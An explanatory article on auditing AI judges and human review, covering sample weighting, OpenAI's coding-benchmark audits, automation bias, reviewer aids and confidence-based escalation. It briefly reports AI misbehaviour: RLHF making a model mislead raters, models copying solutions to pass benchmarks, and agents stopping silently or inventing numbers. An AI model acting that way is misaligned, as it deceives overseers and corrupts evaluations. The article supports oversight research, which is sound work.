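Work that people have approved can still contain many errors. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had already decided in the creditor's favour. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10% the judgment should have been for less money. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise other models' work. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training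 data that raters had called flawless.

A sample of passes fills this gap, but reviewers have to weight the results. Suppose a judge passes 9,500 outputs and fails 500, and reviewers check 100 of each. They disagree with 2 of the passes and 20 of the fails. Pooling the 200 checks gives an error rate of 11%, which is far too high because fails make up half of the sample but only 5% of the verdicts. Scaling each group up to its real size gives about 190 wrong passes and 100 wrong fails, or 2.9% of all verdicts.

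Most of the errors in this example are among the passes, even though a pass is much more likely to be right than a fail. The number of wrong passes is also less certain, because two errors in a sample of 100 passes are compatible with anything from about 20 to 670 in the whole batch. Reviewers should therefore usually spend more of their time on passes.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used balanced sampling. Two people each labelled about 100 claims, half of which a judge had called supported and half unsupported. The judge agreed with one person on 90% of the claims and with the other on 95%. Because the sample had an even mix of verdicts, these figures need the same weighting before being applied to ordinary use.

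### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Expert reviewers can also approve many bad items. To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 coding problems. It removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

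In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the description left open. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one original code change fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. The other seven had various problems.

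The true share is probably higher than 16%, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. The audit was also much more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lax. A lax test lets a model pass, so a problem with one would rarely have reached the auditors. METR's maintainers found lax tests in the same benchmark by reading code that had passed.

Three independent reviewers per problem should have caught more of the flawed problems. Suppose half of the original problems were flawed, one objection was enough to remove a problem, and nobody objected to a good one. For 16% of the remaining problems to be flawed, each reviewer would have to miss about 58% of the flawed problems, if their misses were independent. More likely, the reviewers tended to miss the same ones. For example, a required function name may look natural to anyone who has just read the reference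 solution.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter processed the 731 public tasks, their tests and models' attempts to solve them, and flagged 286 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents explored each task's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

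| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The engineers agreed with the automated review about the type of flaw in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers were better at noticing. They named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review. Both reviews could catch tests that rejected good work.

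The engineers formed their own view of each task before they read the automated analysis, which limited its influence on them. However, all 286 tasks they saw had already been flagged, and none had "not broken" as its most common label. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown whether the engineers were too ready to find fault. It would also have helped to check the other 445 tasks, which no human reviewed. If 5% of those were broken, the engineers' count of broken tasks would rise from 249 to about 271.

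OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find fault with this benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent had scored 31 points on it, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But outsiders can check the individual flaws. In one task, the description asks for a single space and the hidden test expects two. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Only someone who examines passing solutions can discover such copying.

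### When reviewers see the verdict first

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept an automated verdict without checking it. A related effect, *anchoring*, pulls people's judgement towards the first plausible answer they see.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing an AI's suggestions changes the labels people choose. They paid 410 people to mark the themes in excerpts from community discussions, mainly about health and vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. People working without help chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. People who saw the suggestions first chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident.

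The researchers then used both sets of labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, which falls when labels are missed or wrongly added and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who built a gold set from the assisted labels would greatly overestimate the judge.

Checking whether labellers agree wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the suggestions also increase agreement. All five people chose a suggested theme 8% of the time without help, and 38% of the time when the screen had highlighted it in advance. These were paid volunteers doing a subjective task, and experts answering clear-cut questions may be harder to sway.

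Reviewers may find it especially hard to notice what an AI has overlooked. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people labelled medical images with AI help, and an independent panel later relabelled them. On the 27 images that the panel found unambiguous, every case of over-reliance was a failure to notice disease that the AI had also missed. Scoring against the original labels had suggested a more even mix of errors, but those labels counted as healthy 19 images in which the panel saw possible signs of disease, so anyone who spotted those signs was marked wrong.

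Model reviewers can be influenced in the same way. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change a judge's verdict, even when the judge is an agent that can inspect the evidence directly. A developer who uses a second judge to check the first should therefore hide the first verdict from the second judge.

Training can make a model's wrong answers harder for people to reject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write answers that people rate highly. Reviewers had 3 to 10 minutes per answer. After the training, their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long passages and 18% on programming tasks, although the model was no better at either.

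### Which kinds of help work

Hiding all of the AI's work would also deprive reviewers of useful evidence. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested which parts to show (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this work.

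On sentences where the fact-checker was unsure of its verdict, raters without help were right 71% of the time when the verdict was correct and 62% of the time when it was wrong. Showing raters only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 79% when the verdict was correct and 64% when it was wrong, though the second increase was within the margin of error. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was correct, but made raters clearly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. Overall, only the search results and quotations on their own clearly improved accuracy.

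A study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had similar results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% were plausible errors that the researchers had planted. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as people who had the full article, and faster. People who saw an AI's explanation were also fast, but they missed more errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so the study tested one-sided explanations. For complicated answers, the researchers suggest sending people to the full article.

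Explanations did help in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw an AI's answers with its explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answers. The AI alone scored 60%. People with explanations also recovered from the AI's errors more often than any other group, in 47.5% of cases. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can test an explanation against it, which they can't do when the explanation relies on documents they haven't seen.

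Another approach, called evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to choose the law it broke. When the AI was wrong, people using evaluative AI chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than those who saw a conventional explanation.

Citations can also mislead reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI advice raised 46 doctors' accuracy from 71% to 83%. When the AI was right and a doctor had been wrong, the doctor switched 77% of the time if a cited source seemed to support the advice, and 34% of the time if none did. But when the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the share of doctors who kept their own answer fell from 92% to 35% if a source seemed to support the advice.

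The doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported the advice, so part of this difference may arise because doctors who already believed an answer were more willing to say that its source supported it. Even so, reviewers should read the cited passage and ask what they would conclude from it alone.

The experiment with law students was one of the more successful cases. Half of the 66 students received an AI recommendation for each legal requirement, with quotations highlighted in the court documents. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and took a quarter less time. They caught 17 of the 18 excessive claims, compared with 11 for the students without help. They caught most of the wrong recommendations but followed some.

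Two details make the students' own contribution look smaller. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so slower students without AI may have missed defects for lack of time. The AI alone was also within three points of the assisted students on every requirement. People can still add something to a strong AI. McAleese and colleagues found that code reviewers working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

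The best kind of help can change as reviewers gain experience. When the DeepMind team repeated its experiment with more practised raters, their accuracy without help was 83%, up from 75%. Evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Another way to use limited human time is to let the AI judge decide the cases where it is confident and pass the rest to people. Across the 1,918 sentences in the DeepMind study, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% if they also saw the search results and quotations.

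Both results are slightly too favourable. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested it on. The raters who saw the evidence were probably also more practised than those who didn't. In the later round, the combination reached 90.3% with practised raters who saw no evidence.

A follow-up on a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit from combining GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people, none of them chosen for expertise. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time and the combination 69.3%, a difference easily explained by chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

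On tasks that involved spotting deception, the model was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People could have helped, because they noticed manipulation attempts and signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at technical threats. A developer with a task like this should choose cases for human review by type or at random, not by the model's confidence.

Where confidence is informative, the developer still needs to decide how much of it is enough. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a method based on a set of human-labelled examples. It chooses a confidence threshold λ so that

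P(judge agrees with people, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the highest rate of disagreement the developer will accept. The labelled examples could be unrepresentative by chance, so the developer also chooses δ, the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails.

The developer starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the labelled examples above the threshold, then calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. Suppose α and δ are both 10%. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge disagrees on 12 of 200 examples, or 6%, and the upper limit is just under 9%. At the next step, 0.8, it disagrees on 27 of 300, or 9%, but the upper limit is about 11.5%, so the developer stops at 0.9.

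The method works with any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more cases undecided. When Jung and colleagues measured confidence by the probability each model gave to its own verdict, GPT-4 and two cheaper models were overconfident. They got a better measure by showing the model examples of different people's past choices and checking how much its verdict varied.

In a test on summaries, the method used a cascade of three judges and aimed for 90% agreement. It met that target in 91% of 1,000 trials and gave a verdict on 56% of the pairs. People would have had to judge the other 44%, which is a lot of work but much less than judging every pair. Trusting GPT-4's own probabilities gave a verdict on 90% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of trials.

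The guarantee covers average agreement on outputs similar to the labelled examples, so a judge can satisfy it and still be confidently wrong about something rare and serious. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which proposes risk scores for individual verdicts, warns that a verdict with a low score can still be wrong when several judges make the same errors. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

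### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

Too many false alarms can use up the time that reviewers need for real errors. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs 21 automated evaluators, each looking for one kind of failure, such as harmful content, undeserved praise or a reply that stops halfway. Analysts use the flags to help decide whether to change the product, while a separate system handles live moderation. When the company had a second model re-examine 140,000 flags from a six-month period, the second model did not confirm 94% of them.

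Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe three changes in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*. They ran most judges several times and flagged a reply only if every run failed it. They chose the best judge model for each kind of failure. They rewrote many rubrics so that judges failed replies only for clear and substantial problems.

| On 2,482 invented test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
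| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 49% |

An analyst previously had to read about 167 flags to find one real failure, and now has to read two. To check that the judges hadn't become too lenient, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the new judges caught all of them.

The drop in false alarms is too large to be chance, but the exact figures are uncertain because the team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, and used fixed rules to dismiss many of the old flags while checking all of the new ones by hand. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for malformed or cut-off replies, so they are weak evidence of how well the judges detect harmful content. The audit covered only flags, so the number of real failures that both versions missed is also unknown.

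Each judge was tested on only 12 to 79 of the 570 severe examples, so the evidence about any one judge is weaker than 570 examples would provide. A judge that catches 12 out of 12 might have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, and one that catches 79 out of 79 might have a rate as low as 95.4%.

Less obvious failures are more likely to get through. If a judge notices a failure in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will notice that failure in all five runs only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this trade-off for the analysts' queue but say it would be wrong for live moderation. They keep a separate record of replies that failed some runs and passed others. Reading a random sample of those replies would show what the stricter rule misses.

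### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

MagicSchool deliberately planted unambiguous failures and dropped borderline cases. Some of the models that wrote the failures also served as judges, which may have made the failures easier to catch. A system that catches every planted failure of this kind could still miss many real ones.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested automatic monitors on failures that nobody had planted. In 30 ordinary runs, AI agents failed 11 times. Seven stopped silently before finishing, three made up a number and one combined retrieved information without support. The monitors caught only one of the three made-up numbers and were no better than chance at ranking the failures. A five-line program that checked whether the agent had finished caught all seven silent stops. The sample is small, and the agents ran with more randomness than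 the monitors were set up for. However, tests that use planted errors cover only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of.

Planted errors are still a good way to measure how attentive reviewers are. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors and find 8 real ones in the same batch, the batch probably contained about 10 real errors. If the real errors are subtler and reviewers notice only half of them, the batch contained about 16. The most realistic errors to plant are old mistakes that the judge missed and that were discovered later.

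A developer can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same outputs separately:

total errors = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both

If one reviewer finds 10 errors, another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 (10 × 8 ÷ 4). Together they found 14 different errors, so about six remain. If the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as OpenAI's engineers may have done, the estimate will be too low.

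### A plan for 500 reviews

Suppose a judge has passed 9,000 outputs and failed 1,000, and there is time for people to review 500. One reasonable division is:

| What people review | Number | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Random passes | 250 | Estimating how much bad work gets through |
| Random fails | 100 | Estimating how much good work the judge rejects |
| Verdicts where the judge was unsure or judges disagreed | 100 | Correcting individual verdicts |
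| Planted errors | 50 | Measuring how many errors reviewers miss |

The developer should mix the four groups together so that reviewers can't guess the verdict from the group. As when building a gold set, reviewers first label each output blind, using the task and any source documents. They then see the judge's verdict and the passages it cites, and may change their label. The developer keeps both labels and uses the first to measure the judge. If a reviewer changes a label, a second person who hasn't seen the verdict can settle the case.

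Suppose reviewers find 5 bad outputs among the 250 random passes (2%) and catch 40 of the 50 planted errors (80%). Dividing 2% by 0.8 gives an estimate of 2.5%, or about 225 bad outputs among the 9,000 passes. The 100 uncertain verdicts don't belong in this calculation because they aren't a random sample. If reviewers had found nothing wrong in the 250 passes, the upper limit would be 3 ÷ (250 × 0.8), or 1.5%, which is 135 bad outputs among the 9,000.
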